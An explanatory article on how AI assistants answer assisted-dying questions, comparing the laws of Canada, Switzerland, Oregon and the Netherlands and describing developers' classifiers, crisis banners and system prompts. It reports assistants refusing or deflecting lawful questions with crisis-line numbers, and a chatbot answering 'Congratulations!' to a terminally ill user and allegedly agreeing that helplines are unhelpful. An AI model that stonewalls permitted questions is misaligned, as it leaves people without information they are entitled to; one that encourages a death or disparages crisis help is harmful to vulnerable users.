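# How AI Assistants Should Answer Questions About Assisted Dying in Different Countries

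## Assisted dying, suicide and the questions people ask a chatbot

Assisted dying covers any death that another person, usually a clinician, helps bring about at the dying person's request. Canada, the Netherlands and a number of other places regulate it as a medical service, but elsewhere the helper can go to prison. General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini get questions from people in both kinds of places, and their developers have trained them to treat talk of ending one's life as a sign of danger.

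In an invented example, a woman in Toronto tells an AI assistant that she has ALS, a progressive and fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and asks how to apply for MAID (medical assistance in dying, the Canadian legal term). The assistant says it is sorry she is in so much pain, tells her she is not alone, and gives her the number of a 24-hour suicide crisis line. The number is correct, and it might be what another person typing much the same words needs most. But the assistant hasn't explained how to start the legal medical procedure she asked about.

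Chatbots can also err by being too encouraging. According to The Queenslander's *‘Congratulations!’ AI tells user mulling assisted death* (2026), the Australian MP Andrew Hastie told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 about a terminally ill constituent who had told a chatbot they were considering voluntary assisted dying. The chatbot answered "Congratulations!" and called it wonderful news. The inquiry heard the story second-hand, through an email to Hastie, and a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

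The number of people who might meet either failure is hard to estimate. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in late 2025 that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this is more than 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that ChatGPT receives over 40 million healthcare questions a day. The woman in Toronto clearly belongs among the people asking healthcare questions. Whether she would also count in the 0.15% depends on how OpenAI's measure treats a sentence about applying for MAID.

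### The terms, and the quarrel over them

In assisted suicide, the person takes the final step themselves, with another person's help. In euthanasia, a clinician takes the final step at the person's request. MAID in Canada covers both. Americans often use the same initials for "medical aid in dying", which means only assisted suicide, so a user who writes "MAID" may not be in Canada.

Refusing treatment and palliative sedation are both distinct from assisted suicide and euthanasia. A patient may refuse or stop treatment, as when someone with ALS declines a ventilator, and then die of the disease. In palliative sedation, clinicians lower a dying patient's consciousness to relieve symptoms that nothing else relieves, without aiming to cause death. Some ethicists dispute the distinction between palliative sedation and euthanasia, particularly when deep sedation continues until the patient dies,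 but most legal systems and medical bodies accept it. A relative who asks a chatbot about either practice is not asking about assisted dying, even if the question is worded similarly.

Usage varies a good deal outside these definitions. Samaritans, the charity that runs the best-known crisis line in the UK and Ireland, uses "assisted dying" only for terminally ill people with less than six months to live who perform the final act themselves. Its definition of euthanasia includes deaths that the person was unable to request.

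The choice of words is also political. *Voluntary assisted dying should not be described as suicide* (2023), a statement by Australia's leading suicide-prevention organisations, argues that confusing the two can delay crisis help for people in distress and complicate care for people who are already dying. Go Gentle Australia, a charity that campaigns for assisted dying, facilitated the statement. In Britain, the Christian charity CARE takes the opposite position. Its *Assisted Suicide* (2023) rejects "assisted dying" as a campaigning term and asks every outlet that covers the subject to direct readers to suicide support. *Anscombe Centre publishes resource guide on assisted dying, euthanasia and assisted suicide* (2024), a press release from the Catholic-founded Anscombe Bioethics Centre, opens its note to reporters with Samaritans' number and refers to suicide "whether assisted or non-assisted".

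The choice of word can have legal effects too. Australia's federal Criminal Code restricts communication about suicide by phone or internet, which has hindered remote consultations about assisted dying. The Medical Oncology Group of Australia's *Electronic communications must be available for voluntary assisted dying* argues that those provisions should not apply to assisted dying, partly because every state law except Victoria's expressly distinguishes it from suicide.

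Ethicists disagree along similar lines about public policy. BMJ's *What values should a suicide prevention scheme express?* (2026) sets out the argument that when a person's wish to die has proved rational, an absolute commitment to preventing suicide may only force a worse death on them. Susan Pennings disagrees, replying that a prevention scheme also expresses the view that all human life is worthwhile, and that expressing this matters in its own right. Developers can't avoid the dispute entirely, because anyone who builds a safeguard that treats every mention of MAID as suicidal has in effect sided with those who see no difference between assisted dying and suicide.

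### Kinds of question

A team led by Ryan McBain at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked 13 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists to rate the risk of each one. The team then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, according to Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025). All three refused to answer the questions rated riskiest.

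Below that level, the answers no longer followed the clinicians' judgement. ChatGPT gave direct answers to questions in the next band 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, yet avoided answering a low-risk question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Gemini declined to give even basic statistics. The Independent's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries* reports that McBain told the Associated Press Google might have "gone overboard". Developers have since replaced those models, so the results are out of date, but sorting questions before judging answers is still a good method.

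Questions about assisted dying fall into a similar order, from the least sensitive to the most:

1. Whether assisted dying should be legal. Students ask this for essays.
2. What the law says in a given place.
3. Who qualifies. The answer is a list of eligibility criteria, meaning the conditions of diagnosis, prognosis, age, capacity and residence that a law sets.
4. How to apply. This calls for procedural information: whom to contact, the assessments, the waiting periods and the paperwork.
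5. Whether one can travel to another country or state for it.
6. "Should I?"
7. How to support a relative who wants an assisted death.
8. Requests for the means to end a life outside any legal process.

The order is rough and rests on judgement rather than on any panel's ratings. Supporting a relative is near the bottom partly because the law differs between countries. A daughter in Toronto who asks how to help her father through MAID is asking a fairly ordinary question, but in England the same question can involve a crime. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *Assisted dying abroad* (2025) warned healthcare providers that authorities may view help with travel as criminal assistance. Under College of Policing guidance, investigators of a planned assisted suicide establish the travel arrangements, including the port and carrier, and look into who might be encouraging the person. The assistant also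 hears from the relative and not from the person who would die.

People rarely object in principle to an assistant answering questions about the ethics of legalisation or the text of a statute, though an overcautious model sometimes refuses. Under every competing view, the assistant should refuse requests for means outside a legal process, wherever the user lives and whatever reason they give. The disagreement is over the five kinds of question between these. Eligibility criteria and application steps are public information in the places that allow assisted dying, and a person who qualifies has a strong claim to them. But the same information could also reach someone in an acute crisis, who might read it as an invitation. None of the competing views would have the assistant answer yes to "Should I?", but they differ on how far it should discuss the question at all.

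### Five cases

Five invented users make the disagreement concrete.

- (A) A woman in Toronto with ALS asks how to apply for MAID.
- (B) A man in Manchester with Parkinson's disease asks about going to Switzerland.
- (C) A 27-year-old in Utrecht with treatment-resistant depression asks about euthanasia.
- (D) A man in Texas with chronic pain asks whether Oregon would accept him.
- (E) A user with no stated location writes, "I'm tired of living. How do I get MAID?"

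Case A, the woman from the opening exchange, is meant to be the easiest. She names her illness, her city and what she wants, and these details all suggest that she is asking about a lawful service. If a crisis-line number is a sufficient answer for her, then it is for nearly anyone.

The case of the man in Manchester involves both Swiss law, which determines what he may do in Switzerland, and English law, which determines what his family may do for him. An answer that covers only one could leave somebody exposed to a police investigation.

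Dutch law does not rule out euthanasia for psychiatric suffering, so the illness that might make the person in Utrecht eligible is also one that suicide-prevention safeguards are meant to detect. Depression can affect decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, and a chatbot cannot assess whether someone has that capacity.

The accurate answer will probably disappoint the man in Texas, because Oregon's law covers only people with a terminal illness, and chronic pain alone does not qualify. The information itself is less of a risk than what he might do after learning that he isn't eligible.

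Case E is the hardest. A counsellor would take the first sentence as a reason to ask about suicide straight away, but the second is a procedural question. The initials suggest the user is in North America, but not in which country, and the user gives no diagnosis or age. Without the first sentence, the message might come from someone like the woman in Toronto.

### Safe messaging and the crisis line

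The reply that the woman in Toronto received follows long-standing guidelines known as safe messaging, which cover how to speak about suicide without encouraging it. Under Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), journalists should leave out methods, avoid presenting death as a solution to someone's problems, say that suicide is preventable, and give details of a helpline. Australia's Mindframe guidelines, outlined in DARU's *Reporting suicide and mental ill health*, also call for minimal detail on method and location and for information about where to find help.

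The main reason is imitation, which researchers call the Werther effect. Samaritans cites a 2020 research summary in which coverage of celebrity suicides was associated with a 13% rise in suicides over the following month or two, and with a 30% rise in deaths by the same method when the media had reported the method. A smaller body of evidence suggests that stories of people who come through a crisis can protect others (the Papageno effect). This research concerns published stories that reach large audiences, and it does not establish whether a private answer to one person's question works in the same way.

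Some of the advice applies easily to assisted dying, since a chatbot can leave out methods and mention a helpline whatever the user's country. Other parts are harder to apply. Samaritans warns against presenting suicidal behaviour as an understandable response to adversity, but it is hard to describe Canadian law accurately without saying that the state accepts some people's reasons for wanting to die. Samaritans publishes separate guidance for reporting on assisted dying. Its *Assisted Dying Policy Brief* says the charity takes no position on whether the practice is right or what the law should be, because taking one could damage its reputation for non-judgemental support.

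The habit of giving helpline numbers spread from newspapers to chatbots partly because critics said the bots referred too few people to them. SPRC's *ChatGPT’s Responses to Suicide, Addiction, Sexual Assault Crises Raise Questions* describes a 2023 study in which 91% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about suicide, addiction and other crises were accurate, but only 22% referred the user to help. The researchers called for more referrals. A year later, *Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (2024) gave the label "safe" to replies in which ChatGPT and Claude declined to discuss methods and urged the user to seek support. *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that several models of the time gave crisis resources even in response to the harmless question "What is suicide?"

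OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says ChatGPT is trained to respond to suicidal intent by referring users to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the UK, and an international directory of helplines elsewhere. The post appeared on 26 August 2025, the day the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his death. Fortune (2025) covered the lawsuit alongside the RAND study.

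More lawsuits followed. JURIST's *Canada mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026) describes a claim that ChatGPT agreed with a distressed young woman that crisis helplines are unhelpful. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the filing and that the version involved was no longer available. Canada's government has since introduced Bill C-34, which would bring in crisis protocols for chatbots, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Chatbot Implicated in Suicide Prompts Canadian Regulatory Response* (2026). The complaint about too few referrals also persists. Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026), published in October, reports research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at directing people to help.

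A developer therefore has strong reasons to give the number when in doubt. A missed crisis can end in a death and a lawsuit, while a needless referral usually causes the user some irritation. There is also a clinical reason. Suicide.ca's *Is ChatGPT Helpful When You're Having Suicidal Thoughts?* notes that the service's counsellors can assess how much danger a person is in, which general chatbots are not trained to do.

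A needless referral can do harm, though. A participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience chatbot refusals, worried that an unnecessary call to 988 could bring police to the door. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in suicide, argues in *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025) that refusing to discuss the subject encourages secrecy and can feel like rejection.

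The referral has limited value for the woman in Toronto. In a 2019 letter quoted by the anti-abortion and anti-euthanasia group SPUC, Samaritans said that it trains volunteers to give callers who ask about assisted dying the space to talk it through. A Canadian line that did the same would offer her a sympathetic listener, but not an assessment for MAID.

There are three competing views on what she and the other four should get instead, or as well. The first is that suicide prevention should determine the answer in every country, so an assistant should respond first to the possible crisis and leave the route to an assisted death to clinicians and official services. The second is that the answer should follow the law where the user lives. This requires location gating, which means giving or withholding an answer according to where the user appears to be. The third is that everyone should get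 the same information, in a conditional answer that explains the law in each relevant place.

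## What the law allows in Canada, Switzerland, Oregon, the Netherlands and other places

Whatever view its developer takes, an assistant that discusses eligibility has to describe the law accurately. Canada, Switzerland, Oregon and the Netherlands all permit some form of assisted dying, but they differ on how close to death a patient must be, whether mental illness alone can qualify, who administers the lethal drug and whether people from other countries are eligible.

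### Canada

Canada's Parliament legalised medical assistance in dying (MAID) in 2016 by adding exemptions to the Criminal Code, which otherwise makes it a crime to help someone die. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* explains that the exemptions cover only adults. An applicant must also have decision-making capacity, ask voluntarily and be eligible for publicly funded health care, which rules out visitors.

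The applicant must also have a "grievous and irremediable medical condition". CityNews' *A stab in the back* (2026) lists its three parts as an incurable illness, an advanced state of irreversible decline and intolerable suffering. The suffering test is partly subjective because it depends on whether the patient finds the suffering intolerable and whether it can be relieved in a way the patient considers acceptable.

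Two independent doctors or nurse practitioners assess each request. Since 2021 they have followed one of two procedures. *Bill C-41* (2026), a note by the law firm BLG, traces these to the amending act Bill C-7. Track 1 is for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. It has no minimum waiting period, and the Code does not require death to be expected within a set number of months. Track 2 is for everyone else who meets the criteria. Its assessment must take at least 90 days unless the patient is about to lose capacity, and an assessor must have expertise in the condition or consult someone who does.

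In nearly all Canadian cases a clinician administers the drugs, although the law also lets patients do so themselves. The patient must normally consent again just before. A Track 1 patient who has passed the assessment and might lose capacity before the chosen date can waive this final consent in writing.

In 2024, 16,499 people in Canada died with medical assistance, about 5% of all deaths in the country, and 4.4% of these assisted deaths were on Track 2 (Ritchie, 2025). The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* reports that the number of assisted deaths grew by 6.9% that year, down from 16.9% the year before. The note also prepares ministers for questions about a United Nations disability committee, which has called Track 2 discriminatory and wants Canada to repeal it.

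People whose only condition is a mental illness cannot currently have MAID. That exclusion expires on 17 March 2027, and Parliament has spent much of 2026 deciding whether to let it lapse. The Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying, made up of MPs and senators, met six times between 24 March and 5 May before publishing *Medical Assistance in Dying and Mental Disorder*. The report's only recommendation, which both Liberal and Conservative MPs signed, was to exclude mental illness indefinitely (BNN Bloomberg, *Ottawa should ‘indefinitely exclude’ people with mental illness from MAID*, June 2026).

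The government accepted the recommendation and introduced Bill C-41 on 27 October. The bill must pass the House of Commons and the Senate before 17 March, according to CityNews' *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID* (2026). If it doesn't, people whose only condition is a mental illness will automatically become eligible. At the start of November, the bill had only just begun moving through Parliament.

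Much of the disagreement is about whether doctors can predict who will recover. Sanjeev Sockalingam, chief medical officer of the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, told CityNews that this is very hard for an assessor because the outlook can change even for people believed to be treatment-resistant. Tim Holland, a doctor who has provided MAID since it became legal, accepts that depression is harder to judge than metastatic lung cancer. But he points out that doctors also disagree about when a metastatic cancer is incurable, and he thinks they can make the judgement in both cases. Lisa Marr, a retired paramedic in Nova Scotia who has seen more than 20 psychiatrists, called the government's decision "a stab in the back".

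Bill C-41 would also permit advance requests, in which a person with a diagnosis such as dementia asks for an assisted death to take place after they lose capacity. The applicant would have to describe the observable signs of illness that they expect to cause intolerable suffering. Advance requests would be available only in provinces that pass their own laws and set up a place to store the documents. Quebec has allowed them since October 2024 and Alberta has said it will not, according to the Western Standard's *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access*. If the bill passes, the correct answer to a question about dementia will depend on the province.

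### Switzerland

Swiss law on assisted suicide consists mainly of Article 115 of the penal code, which makes helping someone to end their life a crime only if the helper has selfish motives, such as financial gain. The rule dates from 1942, and the first associations offering assistance began forming in 1982, according to the *Grundlagenpapier*, a position paper from Pro Senectute, a Swiss charity for older people. Euthanasia is illegal, so the person must always carry out the act that ends their life themselves.

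Article 115 sets no conditions on illness, age, prognosis or residence. The person must have decision-making capacity, but most of the other conditions come from doctors and private associations. A doctor must examine the person and write a prescription. The medical profession's guidelines call for at least two detailed conversations, normally two weeks or more apart. The association reviews the application and arranges the death. In 2006 the Federal Supreme Court held that mental illness does not automatically disqualify someone, although a person with a mental illness needs a thorough psychiatric report on their capacity.

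In Switzerland, foreigners' access to assisted dying depends on each association's membership rules. Exit, the largest, accepts only Swiss citizens and people who live in Switzerland. Dignitas accepts members from abroad, and most British people who travel to Switzerland for an assisted death go there.

The official figures leave out these visitors because the Federal Statistical Office counts only permanent residents, according to *Onkologische Erkrankungen Langzeitentwicklung von assistiertem und konventionellem Suizid in der Schweiz* (2024), an article on cancer and suicide. Güth, Jox and colleagues (2024) report that assisted suicides among residents rose from 63 in 1999 to almost 1,600 in 2022, or 2.1% of all deaths. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against assisted dying, cites the same office for a 2023 total of 1,729. The number has probably grown since. Swissinfo's *Exit registers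 increase in number of assisted suicides in Switzerland* reports that Exit alone assisted 1,421 people in German- and Italian-speaking Switzerland in 2025, up from 1,235 the year before.

### Oregon

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act took effect in October 1997. The patient must be at least 18, be capable of making and communicating health care decisions, and have a terminal illness that will cause death within six months. Two physicians, one attending and one consulting, must confirm this. The patient makes two spoken requests at least 15 days apart and a written one. Since 2020, doctors have been able to waive the wait for patients unlikely to live that long. Of the patients who received prescriptions in 2025, 30% got this exemption, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026).

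In Oregon, patients take the lethal medication themselves, but a death that follows the terms of the state's Act is not suicide or assisted suicide for any legal purpose. An assistant that calls such a death a suicide when explaining Oregon's law departs from the law's wording.

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act covered only state residents until the legislature removed the residency requirement in 2023. Prescriptions rose by about 29% that year, largely because of this change, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Death with Dignity Act prescriptions continued rise in 2025* (2026). Patients from elsewhere still need two doctors in Oregon to find them eligible. In 2025, only 37 of the 637 people who received prescriptions lived outside the state.

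When the authority compiled its figures, it had counted 400 deaths under the Act in 2025, an estimated 1.0% of all deaths in Oregon. It expects the total to rise as late death certificates arrive. A prescription doesn't always lead to an assisted death. Of the 637 people who received prescriptions, 358 had used theirs and 100 had died of other causes without doing so. The authority did not yet know whether the remaining 179 had used theirs. Prognosis is also uncertain. Of the 400 people who died, 24 had lived beyond the six months their doctors expected.

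### The Netherlands

The Dutch law has been in force since 2002, and under it only a physician may help a patient die. Euthanasia remains a crime unless the doctor reports the death and has met six due-care criteria, which RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the regional committees that review every reported case, sets out:

- The patient's request is voluntary and well considered.
- The suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement.
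- The doctor has informed the patient about their situation and outlook.
- Doctor and patient are both convinced that there is no reasonable alternative.
- At least one independent doctor has seen the patient and given an opinion.
- The doctor carries out the procedure with due medical care.

None of these criteria requires a terminal illness, and the law sets no waiting period or residence rule, though a doctor would find it hard to reach the necessary conviction about a patient who had just arrived from abroad. Any doctor may refuse a patient who meets the criteria, and the committees' coordinating chair notes in the report that euthanasia is not a right.

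The independent doctor should speak to the patient alone. In 2025 the committees noticed that this often wasn't happening and raised the problem with the organisation that trains these doctors. Marie-José Burger, an ethicist on one of the committees, explains in the report that even eye contact with a relative can stop a patient from speaking freely.

In the Netherlands, five committees review cases after the death, and a lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor judge each one. The committees received 10,341 reports in 2025, or 5.97% of all deaths in the country. In 98% of cases, the doctor administered the drugs rather than the patient. The committees found seven doctors at fault that year, five of them for how they carried out the procedure. Such findings go to the public prosecutor and the health inspectorate.

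Psychiatric cases are a small share of the total. There were 138 in 2023, according to Eunews, then 219 in 2024 and 174 in 2025. The committees expect doctors to use "great caution", which includes consulting an independent psychiatrist. One of the seven doctors they faulted in 2025 had not consulted one. Nineteen of that year's psychiatric patients were under 30. Seventeen different doctors reported those cases and the committees faulted none of them, the health minister told parliament in a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate.

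More than half of the psychiatric cases came from doctors at the Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, a specialist centre that takes requests a patient's own doctor finds too complicated or objects to on principle. These figures don't show how likely a psychiatric patient's request is to be granted, because the committees see only the requests that doctors granted. The committees say in their report that refusals may well be more common.

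In the Netherlands, minors can request assisted dying from the age of 12. Those under 16 need their parents' consent, while the parents of 16- and 17-year-olds must take part in the decision. The committees reviewed one such case in 2025, involving a physical illness. A separate committee reviews the ending of life in newborns and children aged 1 to 12 (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport, *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*, 2026). Those deaths don't follow a request under the 2002 law, so they aren't assisted dying as most people use the term.

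In the Netherlands, a written request for euthanasia can replace a spoken one after a patient with dementia loses capacity. Canada is now debating whether to allow this. The Dutch review committees judged 11 such cases in 2025. Nearly all the other dementia patients who received euthanasia that year still had capacity when they died.

| | Canada | Switzerland | Oregon | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
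| Legal basis | Criminal Code exemptions, 2016 | Penal code, Article 115, 1942 | Death with Dignity Act, 1997 | Euthanasia law, 2002 |
| Who qualifies | Adults with capacity and a grievous and irremediable condition | People with capacity; the penal code names no illness | Adults with capacity and a terminal illness, expected to die within six months | Patients aged 12 or over with unbearable suffering and no prospect of improvement |
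| Mental illness alone | Excluded until 17 March 2027; Bill C-41 would extend this indefinitely | Possible, with a psychiatric report | Does not qualify | Possible, with "great caution" |
| Who assesses | Two doctors or nurse practitioners | A doctor, and usually an association | Two physicians | The treating doctor and an independent one; a committee reviews afterwards |
| Minimum wait | None on Track 1; 90 days on Track 2 | None in law; usually two weeks under professional guidelines | 15 days, with exemptions | None |
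| Final step | Nearly always the clinician | The person | The person | Nearly always the doctor |
| Non-residents | No, with few exceptions | Yes, if an association accepts them | Yes, since 2023 | No formal bar, but very difficult |
| Latest official count | 16,499 in 2024 | 1,729 residents in 2023 | 400 in 2025 | 10,341 in 2025 |
| Share of all deaths | About 5% | 2.1% in 2022 | 1.0% | 5.97% |

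The shares are not measures of the same thing. Switzerland's leaves out foreigners, and Oregon's covers only patients close to death.

### Other places

Several other countries and states changed their laws in 2025 or came close. At the end of that year, the parliaments in London, Edinburgh and Paris still had to vote on their bills, so anyone who needs the current position should check with the relevant parliament.

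In England and Wales, the Suicide Act 1961 makes it an offence to encourage or assist a suicide, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution, and under the published policy, a wholly compassionate motive weighs against prosecuting. In June 2025 the House of Commons voted by 314 to 291 for a bill to allow assisted suicide for adults with six months or less to live, and the House of Lords was still debating it at the end of the year. Even if the Lords had agreed, the 1961 Act would probably still apply in 2026, because the bill allowed up to four years for a service to begin.

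Scotland has its own criminal law, under which someone who helps another person die could be charged with culpable homicide. In May 2025, members of the Scottish Parliament voted 70 to 56 to back, in principle, a bill to allow assisted dying for terminally ill adults. The bill needed a final vote before the May 2026 election.

France already allowed deep sedation until death for some dying patients. In May 2025 its National Assembly voted by 305 to 199 to create a right to "aid in dying" for adults with a serious, incurable and life-threatening illness who are French or settled in France. Under the bill, patients would take the lethal drug themselves unless physically unable to. The Senate had not voted by the end of 2025.

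All six Australian states have allowed voluntary assisted dying since late 2023, and the Australian Capital Territory joined them in November 2025. The Northern Territory had no such law at the end of 2025. Most states limit eligibility to people expected to die within six months, or twelve for a neurodegenerative disease, and they generally require a year's residence.

Three American states adopted laws modelled on Oregon's, requiring a prognosis of six months or less and self-administration. Delaware's governor signed its act in May 2025, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Illinois's governor signed its act in December 2025, to take effect in September 2026. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025, and in December Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it with added safeguards. All three states limit access to their own residents, so Oregon is not typical in accepting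 non-residents.

Uruguay went further than any of these states. In October 2025, its Senate gave final approval to a law allowing euthanasia for adults with an incurable illness that causes them unbearable suffering, even if they are not close to death. Slovenia's parliament passed an assisted-dying law in July 2025, but about 53% of voters rejected it in a referendum that November. The result barred parliament from passing the same law again for a year.

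### The five cases under these laws

If residence is left aside for a moment, the five users' conditions fare as follows.

| | Canada | Switzerland | Oregon | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ALS | Likely, once decline is advanced | Possible | Only in the last six months | Possible |
| B: Parkinson's disease | Possible, once decline is advanced | Possible | Only in the last six months | Possible |
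| C: Depression | No, until at least 17 March 2027 | Possible | No | Possible |
| D: Chronic pain | Possible on Track 2 | Possible | No | Possible |
| E: Nothing stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Residence rules exclude many of these options. The woman in Toronto is the only one of the five with a fairly clear route where she lives. She can ask her own doctor or nurse practitioner to start the process, or contact Ontario's care coordination service. To qualify, her decline must be advanced and her suffering intolerable to her, so an ALS diagnosis alone is not enough. But assessors will probably put her on Track 1, which has no minimum wait. Oregon's law would suit her less well even if she lived there. She would have to wait until she was expected to die within six months and then take the lethal medication herself, which ALS can make physically impossible.

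For the man in Manchester, Switzerland is the realistic option. Swiss law doesn't require him to be dying, but he must have mental capacity, which Parkinson's can eventually impair. He also needs an association that accepts foreigners and a Swiss doctor willing to prescribe. He breaks no English law by travelling. A wife who books his flights might be committing an offence, although prosecutors may decide not to charge her. The Westminster bill would have helped him only if he was expected to die within six months.

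The 27-year-old in Utrecht may qualify, but the doctor must be convinced that no reasonable alternative remains, and that test is hard to meet for someone who could have decades of treatment ahead. An independent psychiatrist must also be involved. In Canada the same person would be ineligible today, and would still be ineligible after March if Bill C-41 passes.

The man in Texas doesn't qualify in Oregon because he doesn't meet its terminal-illness requirement. Oregon no longer requires residency, but a model trained on older material could correctly tell him he is ineligible and wrongly give residency as the reason. The Oregon Health Authority found that 37% of people who died under the Act in 2025 had inadequate pain control or were worried about it, but they also had a terminal illness. The Netherlands does accept some patients with chronic pain syndromes, which RTE lists among its "other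 conditions", and Swiss law doesn't exclude them. A complete answer that covers other countries might therefore point him towards Switzerland.

The message in case E doesn't contain enough information to apply any of these laws, and being tired of living does not meet the criteria in Canada, Oregon or the Netherlands. A user in Canada whose tiredness comes from depression alone is not eligible for now, but one whose tiredness comes from advanced cancer could be found eligible within days.

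## What AI developers' rules and safeguards do with these questions

Several systems process the message from the woman in Toronto before she reads a reply. Most of them are designed to detect people in danger of suicide, and any of them can misclassify a question about a legal procedure as a crisis. Some only add a helpline to the screen, so the mistake does her little harm, but others replace the answer.

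### The path of a message

Training has the largest effect on the reply. A developer shows the model examples of good and bad answers and rewards it for producing the good ones. If nearly every training conversation that mentions wanting to die is a crisis, the model can learn to respond to any such mention with sympathy and a crisis line number, even when the user gives a diagnosis and asks about paperwork. Training like this is probably why some models gave crisis resources to people who asked what suicide is.

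OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that they don't yet fully behave that way. Training can lag behind a change in the rules, and it never covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then fail in a new situation. Questions about applying for MAID are a likely place for such failures because they use the vocabulary of a crisis to ask about an administrative process.

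Most chatbot conversations also begin with a system prompt, written instructions that the company places before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the ones for its Claude apps. By early 2026, they instructed Claude that if someone mentioned distress or a difficult experience and then asked for information they could use to harm themselves, it should withhold the information and talk about the distress. This makes sense for most people who write such a message. But having ALS is a difficult experience, and if Claude treated the steps for requesting MAID as information she could use to harm herself, it would leave her question unanswered. OpenAI can likewise vary its rules through system messages, such as by a user's age.

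A developer may run a classifier alongside the main model. This is a small model that estimates how likely a conversation is to involve suicide or self-harm. The developer chooses a threshold, and the product reacts to any conversation that scores above it. A lower threshold flags more people who are in danger, but also more people who aren't.

Because most users are not in danger, even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms. OpenAI reported that 150 in every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A classifier that caught 90% of those 150 and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else (both percentages are invented) would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. People asking about assisted dying would probably be overrepresented among the 1,000, since they use many of the same words as people planning suicide.

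Products handle flagged conversations differently. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT was automatically moving conversations that showed acute distress to models the company considered better at handling them. Switching models could make an answer about MAID better or worse. OpenAI has since retired the model it named, so the arrangement may have changed. The company has kept working on the underlying problem. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, lists a May 2026 OpenAI safety post called "Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations".

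A flag can also bring up a crisis banner. According to Anthropic's December 2025 post on users' wellbeing, a banner appears on Claude's website when the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts or a fictional scenario centred on suicide. It offers the user a helpline to call, a trained person to chat with, or resources for their country. The helplines come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a checked directory covering more than 170 countries. A user in Canada or the United States sees 988, and one in the UK sees Samaritans. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) also names ThroughLine as its source of local helplines.

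The banner is the safeguard most likely to be triggered wrongly by a question about assisted dying, because a fairly crude signal can set it off. Its errors also matter least, since the woman in Toronto can ignore a banner shown beside the application steps. A model that has learned to treat her as suicidal would give her a helpline instead of the steps.

ChatGPT and Claude need some idea of where a user is to show the right helpline, so they already adapt to location in a small way. Guessing the wrong country does limited damage if it only changes a phone number, and the user can usually see that the number is foreign. A wrong guess about which country's law applies would be much harder to notice.

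The answer can also depend on the user's age. In December 2025 OpenAI was starting to roll out a model that predicts whether an account belongs to someone under 18. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to its under-18 version, and an adult has to verify their age to leave it. In that version the assistant takes extra care over suicide and self-harm and encourages teenagers to turn to people they trust offline. The 27-year-old in Utrecht could be given this version by mistake and find the assistant unusually reluctant to discuss Dutch law.

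A 16-year-old in the Netherlands can lawfully request euthanasia. Under the principles for teenagers that OpenAI added in December 2025, an assistant that sees a credible risk should put prevention first and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. A doctor might well give the same advice but would also explain the law.

Human reviewers see only a few conversations. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers looked at conversations about harming other people, and that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. But under parental controls launched the next month, if the system detects signs of self-harm on a linked teenage account, a small trained team reviews the conversation and may alert the parents. Under the policy OpenAI described in August, the company would not have referred an adult to the police for asking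 about MAID.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI updated the Model Spec after the October 2025 version, in December 2025 and again on 18 August 2026. The August changes cover, among other things, how the assistant should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. OpenAI's summaries of the two updates list no change to the euthanasia example or to the self-harm rule for adults, but both updates also included small edits that the summaries don't itemise. The live document has the exact current wording.

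OpenAI gives each rule one of five levels of authority, and higher-level rules override lower-level ones. Rules at all five levels are relevant to assisted dying.

| Level | Who can override it | Rules that bear on assisted dying |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Don't encourage or enable self-harm; don't help with illicit behaviour; don't give detailed steps for harmful activities |
| System | OpenAI | Follow applicable local law, and tell users about anything removed because of it |
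| Developer | A business building on the model | Give information on medical and legal matters without giving professional advice |
| User | The business or the user, by saying so | Stay neutral on moral questions; be supportive about mental health and offer crisis resources where appropriate |
| Guideline | The business or the user, even by implication | Don't avoid a topic just because it is controversial |

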